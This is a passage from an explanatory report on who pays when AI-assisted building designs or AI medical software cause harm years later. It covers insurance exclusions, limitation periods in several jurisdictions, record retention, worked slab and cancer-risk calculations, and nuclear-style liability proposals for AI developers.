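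Big "I" gives no price or limit for the policy, but says it is claims-made, and such policies normally last a year. To be covered in 2046 for a design signed in 2027, the engineer would need to renew 19 times, and each time the insurer could refuse or change the terms. If she had a 95% chance each year of renewing on the same terms, she would have about a 38% chance of still having that cover in 2046. The 95% is illustrative, and probably too high for a new product that insurers have very little loss history to price.

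Rosanes adds that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, fills the gap left by the exclusions. If an admitted insurer fails, its customers can usually turn to a state guarantee fund. Customers of other insurers usually cannot, so a buyer who needs cover to last for decades would also be relying on the insurer's survival.

Another option for large firms is a captive, an insurance company that a business sets up and owns. Fenwick suggests using one to cover claims when commercial policies exclude AI. A captive can offer stable terms because its owner sets them. However, its ability to pay depends on the money its owner puts in, and a small engineering practice could hardly afford one.

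### Whether insurers make design safer

Insurance against mistakes can make people careless, which economists call moral hazard. Some scholars think insurers can more than make up for this by acting as private regulators. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to identify when they do. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, although other organisations funded the research.

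Trout argues that insurance can only improve on the care that people already take, so the potential gain is largest where their incentives are poor, for example because they could not pay the damages they might owe or are overconfident. To achieve that gain, insurers can make customers bear part of each loss, charge careless customers more, inspect, refuse cover to firms without proper safeguards, and pay for safety research. Trout finds that they do this best for large commercial customers and potentially ruinous losses, where a single policy justifies the cost of inspection. Specialised insurers and mutuals, which their customers own, do better than general insurers. In the studies he reviews, insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution such as oil spills, but for small, frequent spills it had little benefit or made matters worse.

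Late-appearing harm is a promising case by the first test, since a firm that may not exist in 2046 has little reason to care about it. Trout nevertheless thinks insurers cannot manage long-tail risks, because the delay makes most of their tools ineffective. A deductible is useless if the firm has closed by the time of the claim. Raising a careless firm's premium after a loss does not work if the loss comes 20 years later, and by then it may be hard to establish which firm was careless or what it did. Underwriters may also underprice long-tail policies to win business now, leaving the losses to their successors.

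Trout considers these problems especially acute for occurrence policies. Claims-made cover protects the insurer from them, but an insurer that can drop the engineer or exclude AI at any renewal has little reason in 2027 to pay for a check that would prevent a failure in 2046. The *contrôleur technique* in France is a better example of insurers improving care, because the insurer there is committed for ten years.

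Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more sceptical of regulation by insurance. Their 2025 paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draws on the record of cyber insurance. According to Trout, they found that cyber insurers have helped clients reduce their legal liability in ways that increased the risk of harm, by hiring lawyers who bury damaging information. Trout accepts that this is the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail, but argues that clear, strict liability makes it less likely because it leaves lawyers less to argue about.

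Their objection applies only partly to structural design. Hackers change their methods, so cyber insurers struggle to learn which precautions work, whereas the loads on a column follow known physics and an independent engineer can check them. The worry about buried information is more serious, because much may depend on an AI tool's logs. For now, insurers are encouraging record-keeping. Great American Insurance Group's *Key Risk Areas and Mitigation Strategies When Using AI Tools* advises designers to document how they use AI and not to rely on it alone for critical calculations. This advice does the insurer no harm as long as the records mostly help its clients defend themselves. But if a shared flaw were discovered, the same records would show which buildings had it, and an insurer facing hundreds of claims might prefer that its clients had kept fewer records.

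Exclusions also weaken the case for using insurers as regulators, since an insurer that will not pay for AI mistakes has no reason to prevent them. According to Big "I", analysts at Insuraviews, a firm that tracks policy filings, expect some insurers to restore cover for AI use that the customer discloses and an auditor can check. Cover on those terms would give engineers a reason to keep logs, at least for as long as they renew their policies.

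## An AI-assisted building design that fails after 8, 18 and 40 years

In the hypothetical block of flats, the AI tool understated the load at some columns. Suppose it misread one dimension. Most columns stand 7 metres apart in both directions, and each holds up the floor halfway to its neighbours, an area of 49 square metres. At a few columns the spacing is 9 metres one way, so each of these holds up 63 square metres, but the tool used 49 for every column.

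Safety factors in the design code bring the expected weight of floor, furniture and people to about 12 kilonewtons per square metre (a kilonewton is the weight of about 100 kilograms). The engineer compares the load at each column with the slab's resistance to punching shear. In a simplified form of the American formula, that resistance in newtons is

0.33 × √f × b × d

where f is the strength of the concrete (30 megapascals), b is the length of the line around the column along which the slab would tear (2,400 millimetres) and d is the working depth of the slab (200 millimetres). The result is 868 kilonewtons, of which the code lets her count on three-quarters, or 651.

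| At a widely spaced column | With the tool's dimension | With the right dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 49 m² | 63 m² |
| Design load | 588 kN | 756 kN |
| Strength she may count on | 651 kN | 651 kN |
| Result | Passes | Overloaded by 16% |

The slab stands at first because real loads are much lower than design loads. With 7.3 kilonewtons of permanent weight per square metre and half a kilonewton of furniture and people, the column carries 491 kilonewtons, or 57% of the joint's original strength of 868. Years later a refurbishment adds stone floors and masonry partitions weighing 3 kilonewtons per square metre. By then poor concrete and age have reduced the joint's strength by 15%, to about 740 kilonewtons. On a crowded day, with 2 kilonewtons of people and furniture per square metre, the load reaches 775 and the slab fails. A joint sized for the right load would have started at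 1,008 kilonewtons and still held 857 after losing the same 15%. The slab would therefore have stood without the original mistake, although the refurbishment and the poor concrete also contributed to the failure.

The engineering is the same whether this happens in 2036, 2046 or 2068, but the date largely decides who pays.

### Who answers at sign-off

Professional bodies and licensing boards agree that the engineer of record answers for the slab, however much of the work the tool did. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) relays the position of NCEES, the national council of American licensing boards, that licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility, must independently check AI output before using it, and should document the methods, data and assumptions behind it.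 Idaho has not made this law. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) also leaves responsibility for the final decision with the engineer. Under French law, an AI system can never be personally liable, according to a note by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2025).

In Britain, the Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* holds anyone who uses a language model responsible for the work. It recommends treating the model's output like an inexperienced junior's and not letting the model do the calculations. That last recommendation, from mid-2025, already looks dated for systems like the one Luo and colleagues built, which leave the arithmetic to a physics engine. But a physics engine would not catch a misread dimension. The law firm Beale & Co reports that 59% of British architects' practices now use AI. The architects' professional body only advises them on its use, while the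 surveyors' body has a standard it can enforce.

North Carolina's licensing board for engineers goes further in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which requires engineers who use AI to be able to reproduce its output without any AI program. If the engineer had done this for the slab, she would have read the column spacing off the architect's plan and found the mistake in a minute or two. But the guidelines require only the ability, so she could meet this requirement without doing the calculation.

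Unlike French owners, owners suing for negligence must show that the engineer was careless, and the standard for carelessness may shift. Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI revolution* (2025), an article by an American law firm, explains that courts compare a designer with competent peers and do not demand the best available technology. It predicts that once most peers use AI, refusing to use it may look negligent. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 engineering leaders, clients, insurers, lawyers and others. Participants insisted that responsibility stays with the engineer, but the report warns that firms may one day have to explain why they did not use an AI review. In a trial in 2046, the engineer could be accused both of relying on one AI tool in 2027 and of failing to check its work with another.

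### One design, two project files

Two engineers can produce the same design and end up in different legal positions. Naser (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, imagines two versions of a mid-rise building with identical steel connections. In the first, the engineer uses a machine-learning model as a preliminary sizing tool. She checks its results by hand where she can and brackets them with conservative estimates where she cannot. She records each time she overrules the model and why, and lists the steel grades and frame types for which it is valid. Another engineer could repeat the design without the model.

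In the second version, she enters the building's geometry and loads into a vendor's web portal, then copies the results onto the drawings. Her file contains screenshots, a few spot checks, the vendor's claim of 95% reliability and a licence full of disclaimers.

Naser argues that a court would judge the first engineer by the ordinary negligence standard, that her professional insurance would cover the claim, and that the vendor's licence would protect it. In the second case, the claimant could argue that the design was a defective product, which would allow a strict liability claim. The claimant could also accuse the engineer of "plan stamping" (signing work she did not direct) and might sue the vendor too.

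This is an engineer's prediction about American law. The strict liability part is less certain, because American courts have generally treated building design as a service. If Naser is right, victims would, oddly, have an easier claim against the engineer who copied the output. But her insurance might pay them less, since product cover and professional cover have different terms. In France the distinction would matter little to the owners, who can rely on strict liability either way.

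The comparison also holds only if both designs are sound. In the slab case, the two engineers would have produced different buildings, because the first would have noticed the 9-metre spacing. The records affect who pays after a failure, but noticing the spacing could have prevented it.

Naser's second pair of cases concerns disclosure. One firm tells the owner and the building authority that it used machine learning for preliminary sizing, and where the method is less reliable. The other writes only of "advanced analysis methods". Eighteen months after people move in, the owner converts part of the building to dense storage, a moderate wind shakes it, and partitions crack. The second firm is in a weaker position, even though its design met the code, because the owner can argue that he would have limited the loads or monitored the building if he had known. For the flats, a disclosure like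 the first firm's might help more than any lawsuit, because a contractor planning stone floors in 2045 who read that software had sized the slab, and that nobody had checked the loads, would have good reason to recalculate it first.

### Four legal systems and three dates

Suppose the vendor put the tool on the European market in March 2027. The client accepts the finished block in June 2028, and the authority issues its first certificate of occupancy that month. Each failure also happens in June.

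| Claim | Time starts | Time ends | Failure in 2036 (year 8) | Failure in 2046 (year 18) | Failure in 2068 (year 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, ten-year liability of the engineer | Acceptance, June 2028 | June 2038 | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Florida, suits over the building's design | First certificate of occupancy, June 2028 | June 2035 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| England, 1972 Act claim against the engineer | Completion, June 2028 | June 2043 | In time | Too late | Too late |
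| England, negligence claim by someone the slab injures | Injury, or learning of its cause | Three years later | In time | In time | In time |
| EU directive, claim against the tool vendor | Tool's first supply, March 2027 | March 2037 | In time, for injury and damage to private property | Too late | Too late |

In France, a failing slab clearly counts as serious damage. The government has told the Assemblée nationale that an engineering consultancy bears the liability for such damage if its study was faulty, though an earlier written answer limited this to consultancies acting as principal contractor. If the architect had hired the engineer as a subcontractor, the owners would have to prove fault, and their time to claim would still end in June 2038.

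Florida's answer for year 8 is the harshest, since the owners miss its seven-year cut-off by a year. A special rule for condominiums might help them. *Condo owners take note* (PropertyCasualty360, 2023) and *Florida's Proposed HB 255* (Maranges, 2026) both describe the rule as delaying the start of the limitation period. According to the first, the period begins only once flat owners elect a majority of the association's board. If the delay also applied to the seven-year cut-off, an association that took control in 2030 could sue until 2037, but House staff assumed in 2015 that it did not.

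If the slab had cracked in early 2035, the owners could have sued the engineer just in time. Under the Florida Statutes, she would then have had up to a year after being served to bring others, such as the contractor, into the case, even after the seven years had ended.

English law gives the flat owners until 2043 to sue, five years more than French law. It also has no long-stop for injury claims in negligence, so a resident hit by falling concrete in 2068 could still sue. She would have to prove that the engineer's work fell below the standard of a competent engineer 41 years earlier, probably with no living witness.

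Under the EU directive, a victim in June 2036 has only nine months left to claim, and that deadline depends on when the vendor launched the product. If the vendor had first supplied the tool in January 2026, the claim would have expired five months before the slab failed. It would also have fallen under the old directive, which did not clearly cover software. A victim in 2046 cannot use the 25-year limit, because a crushed leg is not a latent injury. Owners in England cannot use the directive.

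### Following the money

The French claim in 2036 is the most likely to be paid. If repairs cost 2 million euros, the owners' insurer pays within months and then recovers the engineer's share from her insurer. This works even if she has closed her firm, provided that both insurers are still solvent.

In England the owners would probably go to the developer first, and the developer would sue the engineer. Her cover would depend on her 2036 insurance policy, which may exclude claims involving AI. If she has closed her firm and stopped buying run-off cover, the owners or the developer can ask the High Court to make associated companies pay, but small practices seldom have any.

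The resident injured in 2068 has a right to sue but probably nobody to collect from. The engineer would be 86, if she is alive, and her claims-made policy from 2027 would not cover the claim. The resident's lawyer would look for someone still in business who was careless recently, such as the building's manager or the firm that laid the stone floors. Victims at Surfside collected mainly from such parties.

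In Florida, the owners bear the cost whether the building fails after 8, 18 or 40 years, unless their property insurance covers the damage. According to Insurance Journal (2024), insurers cannot recover what they pay for damage that occurs after seven years, even when a contractor's negligence caused it.

A person hurt in a European block in 2036 can claim the full amount from the vendor, whose licence terms do not bind her. The vendor might answer that the tool was not defective, because it sold the tool to professionals and told them to check the results. That argument is reasonable for an unusual error, but much weaker if the vendor knew that its tool often misread column spacings. If the vendor pays, it may be able to claim part of the money from the engineer or her insurer.

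### Why the vendor pays so little

When nobody is hurt and the only loss is the cost of repairs, the vendor usually pays almost nothing. It has no contract with the owners, so it is probably not a builder under French law and does not carry ten-year liability. In England it is unlikely to owe a duty under the 1972 Act, because it took on no work in providing the flats.

The engineer did have a contract with the vendor, but the licence limits what she can recover. Suppose she paid 6,000 euros a year and the licence caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. Her insurer, having paid 2 million, could recover at most 6,000, or 0.3%. French courts can strike out some such clauses, for example if the vendor was grossly negligent. But in July 2024 the Cour de cassation held that an outsider who sues over the breach of someone else's contract can be bound by the limits in that contract. Owners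 who sue the vendor directly could therefore face the same cap.

Even without a cap, the engineer may be too late to sue the vendor. English law generally allows six years from a breach of contract, so a claim for a 2027 breach expires in 2033, three years before the first failure. Florida allows five years for a written contract, so the claim would expire in 2032. The owners' long-stops run from the building's completion, but her time limit runs from the tool's error and ends before the slab shows any damage. The licence probably also specifies a governing law chosen by the vendor.

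The vendor could occasionally be worse off for falling outside the builders' regime. French builders' liability ends after ten years, but an ordinary fault claim expires five years after the victim knew or should have known the facts, with a 20-year limit whose starting point is open to argument. Owners who discovered in 2046 that the vendor had concealed a known flaw might therefore still be able to sue the vendor, eight years after they lost the right to sue the engineer.

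Florida's 12-year cut-off for product claims has a similar oddity. According to an article from The Florida Bar, it bars a suit if the harm came from using the product more than 12 years after delivery. The engineer used the tool in 2027, soon after delivery, so the cut-off, read literally, would not stop a resident injured in 2046 from suing the vendor. The vendor would reply that online software is not a product, or that the suit is really about the design of a building and so falls under the seven-year limit. Either argument could well succeed, and neither route would normally cover a repair bill.

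### What a court would need in 2046

To show that the slab was too weak, an expert needs only the drawings and the sum at the start of the story. Who caused the weakness is a separate matter and needs different records:

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Signed drawings and calculations | Whether the slab was too weak, and by how much |
| The plan and instructions the engineer gave the tool | Whether she or the tool got the spacing wrong |
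| The tool's output | Whether she changed anything before signing |
| Her own checks, with dates | Whether she took the care expected in 2027 |
| Tool version, underlying model and settings | Which other buildings may have the same flaw |

Guidance covers most of this list. North Carolina's board wants engineers to keep records of data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the tool and validation procedures. When designers hand over work for the more demanding classes of independent check, the Institution of Structural Engineers asks them to record which language model they used. Its companion page, *Implementing AI in structural engineering*, recommends that firms be able to trace projects that a faulty tool may have affected. MG+M, a law firm that advises designers, expects such documentation to become increasingly important in defending decisions (*Design Professionals Roundtable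 Recap*, 2026).

The people the ACEC Research Institute interviewed were less demanding. Most did not want firms to document every use of AI, and thought it more important to record why the engineer made her decision. That record would help an engineer defend herself against a charge of carelessness, but it would be of little use to the owners of the next building designed with the same tool, because it would not give them the model version they need.

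### How long the records last

Florida engineers have to keep sealed documents and the related calculations for only three years, according to *Record Keeping, Retention for Florida Engineers* from the state's licensing board, FBPE. Under that rule, the engineer could delete everything in 2030, five years before the owners' right to sue ends. North Carolina's guidelines set no minimum period. In France the owner's insurer holds a file on the finished building, and in England a tall block has a "golden thread" of safety information, but neither record has to include the AI tool's logs.

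The EU's AI Act probably does not help. It requires logging for high-risk systems, which include safety components in critical infrastructure and in certain products (European Commission, *AI Act*). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) summarises the eight areas of use that the Act treats as high-risk. Infrastructure in that list means managing road traffic, digital networks and utility supply, and none of the eight areas is the design of buildings. A tool that sizes the slab of a block of flats therefore seems to fall outside the logging rules, although one that operates the building's lifts might be covered.

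The rules would also have come too late for most designs signed in 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Even after those dates, many logs need to be kept for only six months. The Act's duties for general-purpose models already apply, but they cover documentation of the model, not records of what an engineer asked it.

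Vendors have little reason to keep more data than they must. Storing clients' drawings costs money, creates a security risk and preserves evidence for claimants. Engineers and their clients may also prefer deletion. The Institution of Structural Engineers warns that web-based models may log what users type for some time even if the provider claims not to store it, and tells engineers not to enter confidential project data. This is sensible for privacy, but an engineer who chooses a service that keeps nothing has to save the inputs and outputs herself, which would take up a few megabytes for one slab.

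The model may disappear before the records do. Companies that sell access to large models usually withdraw a version within a few years, though they often keep its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise is useful, but it depends on the company surviving, as did the French insurance policies that Elite sold. It also does not cover the software around the model. In a design tool, this includes the vendor's hidden instructions, the building-code extracts the tool looks up and the program that reads the plan, any of which could have produced the 7-metre figure.

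A firm can avoid much of this by running a model on its own computers and archiving the whole system, but somebody would have to keep the archived copy working for decades. The Institution of Structural Engineers recommends such "siloed" models for confidential data, though they may lack the latest features.

### What rerunning the model would prove

Lawyers in 2046 will have little need to rerun the 2027 model if the engineer's inputs and the tool's output both survive. The files will show what she entered and what the tool returned, and a wrong spacing that appears only in the output points to the tool. If the inputs are lost, a rerun proves nothing, because nobody knows what to enter.

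A rerun helps most when the inputs survive and the output does not, but a language model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose the tool misreads this plan 2% of the time. The chance that 20 reruns are all correct is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so 20 correct reruns would be weak evidence that the tool read the plan correctly in 2027. An expert would need about 150 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Seeing it would show that the tool could make the mistake, but not that it did so in 2027. If the tool misread the plan every time, the case against the vendor would be strong.

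Rerunning the old model would be more valuable outside the courtroom. If one slab fails in 2036, engineers could run a few hundred plans through it, learn which layouts it misread, and inspect only the buildings with those layouts. This could prevent collapses, and it requires keeping the model for 9 years rather than 41.

### The objection that nothing is new

Since January 1993, a one-sentence rule in the Florida Administrative Code, *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993), has made the state's engineers responsible for the results of any software they use. Clark Hill traces the profession's computer programs back to punch cards in the 1970s. Senior engineers have told Prevatt that AI is another tool, like the slide rule, the calculator and finite element software, which calculates how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces.

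Older software has also caused this kind of mistake. In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank during a test because a finite element analysis had understated the shear in its walls by 47%. Hand calculations after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, and the base had failed at 65. The engineers answered for the error without any special law on finite element analysis.

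The objection is right about the owners' claim against the engineer. Her duty is the same, the drawings prove the weakness in the same way, and a simple hand calculation would have caught both mistakes. Anyone who wants new rules on who signs for AI-assisted designs has to explain what is wrong with the 1993 sentence.

It is less convincing about checking. A second engineer is valuable because she is likely to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tool misreads 1 plan in 100 and an independent checker misses 1 error in 10. Then 1 design in 1,000 goes ahead with the mistake. If the checker uses a tool built on the same model, which repeats the misreading 8 times in 10, that rises to 8 in 1,000. The Institution of Structural Engineers notes that many companies' tools are "wrappers" around the same few commercial models, sold under different names.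 For the more demanding independent checks, it says that the checker should not use any tool based on the designer's model. Two engineers could break this rule without knowing it if neither vendor tells them which model its tool uses.

The other real change is the loss of records. An engineer who bought a structural program in 1995 owned a copy that gave the same answer every time, and with some effort an expert can probably still run it. The Sleipner investigators had recent calculations and access to the people who had done them. An engineer who uses an online AI tool never has a copy of it, and the tool may change without notice, give varying answers and disappear. The 1993 rule holds her responsible for its results but does not help her show in 2046 what they were.

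### Using AI to find the flaw first

AI could also find the weak slab before it fails. Batinfo's *Socotec and Freeda join forces on Lia* reports that Socotec, a large inspection company, has partnered with Freeda, a French firm whose AI reads architectural plans. A tool that measured column spacings from the plan and compared them with the engineer's loads would catch this mistake before construction, unless it had the same flaw as the design tool.

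The same could work for existing buildings whose drawings survive. Suppose a tool scans 1,000 blocks, 5 of which have a serious defect. It detects 90% of the defective blocks and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag about 54 blocks, 4 or 5 of them defective. If an engineer charges 10,000 dollars to check each flagged block, finding each defective one would cost about 120,000 dollars, far less than a 2 million dollar repair or a collapse. But most of the flagged blocks would be sound, and their owners might have to explain the warning to buyers and insurers while they waited for the check.

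Sensors can monitor a building continuously, but they protect it only if people keep responding to them. In Naser's third pair of cases, two identical offices have floors like the slab and a machine-learning system that turns sensor readings into a daily index of punching risk. Everyone must leave if the index reaches 0.85. Above 0.65, staff must consult the engineer if anything unusual is happening, such as a large event. Furniture removals keep setting off false alarms, so the engineer raises the lower threshold to 0.70. In one building she revises the written protocol and keeps the rule about unusual events. In the other she sends an email, which staff take to mean that anything under 0.70 is fine.

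Four months later a conference with heavy equipment raises the index to 0.68. Staff in the first building call the engineer, but staff in the second do nothing. Nobody is hurt in either building, but the misunderstanding arose within months, and the flats may stand for a century under dozens of managers.

An early warning also affects the owners' right to sue. In England, BDW could pursue its engineer even though nothing had yet failed. In France, a calculation in 2037 showing that the slab was weak would fall within the ten years, but the owners might struggle to prove serious damage without a crack. In Florida, a warning can shorten the time owners have to sue, because it starts the four-year limit. An association that received a clear warning about the slab in 2029 and ignored it could lose its claim in 2033, two years before the final cut-off.

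## Harm from AI systems themselves, and the nuclear liability model

The engineer who signed the slab design left the flat owners a name, a date and drawings, but AI systems can also injure people where nobody signs anything comparable, for example when they steer a machine, adjust a medical treatment or act on their own across a network. Several proposals for such cases borrow from nuclear liability law, which has long had to deal with accidents too large for any company to pay for and illnesses that appear decades later. The nuclear rules would suit a sudden disaster involving one developer's system fairly well, but they would do little for people whom a system harms slightly and whose illness appears late.

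### When there is no single sign-off

A fictional company sells software that plans radiation treatment for cancer. The company built it on another firm's image model and trained it further on scans from several hospitals, and each hospital then tunes it to its own machines. Because of a flaw, the software gives healthy tissue slightly more radiation than the doctors intend. A specialist approves the plan for each of 10,000 patients, but the extra dose is within the normal variation between plans, so nobody could notice it by looking at a single plan.

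The software also keeps changing. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers already update their models almost weekly, and thinks continuous learning may make "the model" a poor unit for regulation. He would regulate the company instead. If the planning software changed every week for two years, the 10,000 patients would be spread over about 100 versions. A hospital that recorded only the product's name could not tell which patients had been treated with a flawed version.

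Tracing the flaw back to a firm is just as difficult. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes how an error in a general-purpose model can spread to every product built on it and persist as other firms adapt the model. Small errors can also add up unnoticed in systems that stay in use for years. Tran's examples of slow harm include biased algorithms and the gradual loss of reliable information. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, doubts that liability can deal with harm like this, because the chain of causes is too long. The radiotherapy patients would still lose in court, even though their case is easier because they have a recognised illness and their hospitals know who they are.

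### 500 cancers, of which the software caused 100

Suppose that 4% of these patients would have developed a second cancer later in life anyway, and that the extra radiation raises this to 5%. That makes 500 cancers instead of 400, so the software caused about 100. Nobody can tell which 100. The risk is 1.25 times what it would have been, and the chance that the software caused any particular patient's cancer is

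(1.25 − 1) / 1.25 = 20%

Courts normally ask whether the defendant probably caused the harm, which means a chance above 50%. All 500 patients would therefore lose, even if the company admitted causing 100 cancers. The English *Fairchild* rule on asbestos would probably not help them, because these cancers have several possible causes.

The usual test also produces a sudden jump in what the company owes. If each cancer costs the patient 500,000 dollars, the totals are these:

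| Cancers among the 10,000 | Caused by the software | Chance in each case | Company pays under the usual test | Cost of the cancers it caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 20% | Nothing | $50m |
| 799 | 399 | 49.9% | Nothing | $199.5m |
| 801 | 401 | 50.1% | $400.5m | $200.5m |

The company pays nothing until its software has doubled the risk of cancer, and then it must compensate every patient who develops the disease, including those who would have developed it anyway. The more common a disease is, the more harm a product can do before anyone can win a case. With a background rate of 30%, the software could cause almost 3,000 cancers among these patients without the company losing a case.

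The 20% is an average, and some patients could have a stronger case. Suppose that 1,000 of them are young, and that the extra dose raises their cancer risk from 1% to 2.5%. The software would then have caused 15 of their 25 cancers, so the chance that it caused any one of them would be 60%, and each of the 25 patients could win. The formula also leaves out patients who would have developed cancer anyway but whom the radiation made ill sooner. For both reasons, experts would probably spend much of a real trial arguing about which group a patient belongs to.

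### Paying for a 20% chance

A court could instead award damages in proportion to the chance that the company caused each patient's cancer. Each of the 500 patients would receive 100,000 dollars, and the company would pay 50 million, the cost of the harm it did. But the 100 patients it made ill would recover only a fifth of their losses, and the other 400 would receive money for cancers it did not cause. Courts have accepted this reasoning in limited settings. California's market-share rule for the drug DES divides liability by probability, and many American states compensate patients whose doctor's mistake reduced their chance of recovery. England's highest court refused to allow compensation for a reduced chance of recovery in 2005.

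Since the 1980s, British nuclear employers and trade unions have had a scheme outside the courts, the Compensation Scheme for Radiation-Linked Diseases, that pays workers according to the chance that radiation caused their cancer. It pays in full when that chance is at least 50%, three-quarters from 40%, half from 30% and a quarter from 20%. The radiotherapy patients would just qualify for the lowest payment. The scheme can estimate these chances because employers measured each worker's dose and kept the records. An American programme for nuclear weapons workers keeps the 50% threshold but applies it to the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range, so a worker whose best estimate is well below 50% can still qualify.

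Another option is to pay everyone for the added risk as soon as someone finds the flaw. An extra 1% chance of a 500,000-dollar loss is worth 5,000 dollars, and 10,000 such payments again add up to 50 million. Patients could claim while the company still existed, rather than 20 years later. But courts generally want an actual injury, and 5,000 dollars would cover only 1% of the loss for each of the 100 who later became ill because of the software. Some American states instead let exposed people recover the cost of medical check-ups, which is more useful to those who will develop a cancer that doctors can treat early.

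Someone has to discover the harm before any of these remedies can apply. A hospital that treated 200 of the patients would see about 10 second cancers instead of 8, a difference that chance could easily produce. A registry that followed all 10,000 and compared them with 10,000 similar patients would see about 500 second cancers in the first group and 400 in the second. The standard deviation of that difference is about 29, so a gap of 100 would be unlikely to be due to chance. The registry would need to record the software version each patient was treated with. It would also need patients treated without the software, and there might be none if every hospital used tools built on the same model.

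Even a successful registry would find the cancers only decades later, when the company might have closed. A fund could collect the money in advance. Suppose one planning product in 20 has a flaw like this one, and each product treats 10,000 patients. A levy of about 103 dollars per patient on all 20 products, invested at 3% a year above inflation, would grow to 50 million dollars in 30 years, enough to compensate the flawed product's victims. If three products in 20 were flawed, the fund would have a third of the money it needed. Given the Manville asbestos trust's experience, an adjustable annual levy looks safer than a fixed fund.

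### How nuclear liability works

Under the main international treaties on nuclear liability, the Paris and Vienna conventions, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident without proof of fault, and nobody else is. Lawyers call this channelling. People injured in an accident therefore do not have to find out whether a valve failed or an engineer or maintenance firm made a mistake. The operator must carry insurance or other financial cover up to a set amount, and claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened.

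Tran describes three layers of compensation under the revised Paris convention. The operator's cover provides at least 700 million euros, the state where the plant stands adds 500 million, and the member states together add 300 million. The Vienna convention lets each country set more of the amounts itself.

Before their revisions, the conventions generally gave victims ten years from the accident to claim. The revisions kept ten years for property damage but allowed 30 for death and injury, because cancers caused by radiation can take decades to appear. Private insurers were reluctant to cover claims made so late, which was one reason the revised Paris rules, agreed in 2004, took effect only in 2022. The 30 years still run from the accident, so a child exposed at five who develops cancer at 40 would be too late to claim. The European Court of Human Rights objected to this kind of starting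 date in the Swiss asbestos cases.

The United States has its own law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that utilities and reactor suppliers would not build plants without a limit on their liability. Reactor owners assume all liability for damage to the public, up to that limit, and the industry shares the cost of a large accident. The current amounts, which the Code of Federal Regulations still gave in August 2026, are these for a single accident:

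| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | The plant's insurer | $500m |
| Payments after the accident | All 95 covered reactors, up to $158m each | About $15.0bn |
| Possible 5% surcharge | The same reactors | About $0.75bn |
| Anything above this | Congress decides | Not set |

Reactor owners' liability is limited to about 15.5 billion dollars, or 16.3 billion with the surcharge. Victims might wait for much of it, because owners owe at most 24.7 million dollars per reactor per year, which spreads the industry's payments over more than six years.

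Nobody had any experience with claims from commercial reactors in 1957, yet insurance for them is now cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about 1.1 million dollars, or 0.2% of the 500 million insured. Few accidents and many inspections presumably explain part of the low price. The premium also covers only the first layer of insurance, and nobody charges the industry for the risk above the liability limit.

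Price-Anderson also contains two rules designed for late illness, according to the text on OpenJurist. If an accident counts as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the regulator can make operators give up any defence based on time limits, as long as the victim sues within three years of when she could have known of her injury and its cause, however long after the accident that is. If claims may exceed the liability limit, nobody can pay out more than 15% of it without a court's approval, and the plan for sharing the rest must set money aside for injuries that nobody has discovered yet.

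The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 tested the system. Insurers were already paying living expenses by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and they later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about 71 million dollars in all, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. People who fell ill later did much worse. The regulator decided that the accident was not an extraordinary occurrence, so ordinary time limits and defences applied. Some 2,000 people sued over illnesses that they blamed on the release. Because of channelling, they knew whom to sue, but they still had to prove what had made them ill, and their suits failed mainly because they could not show that they had received a large enough dose.

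### Proposals for AI developers

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a close copy of the nuclear model. Developers of the most advanced AI models would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, or the people and infrastructure affected. Developers would have to insure this liability.

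A year later, Trout worked out the insurance requirement in more detail. It would apply only to a few leading developers and to named catastrophic risks, with cover of about 2 billion dollars or more each. The policies would have to cover attacks with biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure, which ordinary policies exclude. Developers could not meet the requirement through an insurer they own, and only financially strong insurers would qualify. Trout hopes developers would then set up a mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. If they failed to, the government could compel insurers to form a pool.

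The market would not supply this cover by itself. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of it at 6% to 10% of the sum insured each year, roughly 30 to 45 times the nuclear rate. He expects nobody to sell cover much above 500 million dollars. He accepts that insurers will struggle to judge how risky each company's technology is, but thinks they could charge by the scale and type of its business. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance will probably not make companies bear the cost of the harm they do unless they are liable for it.

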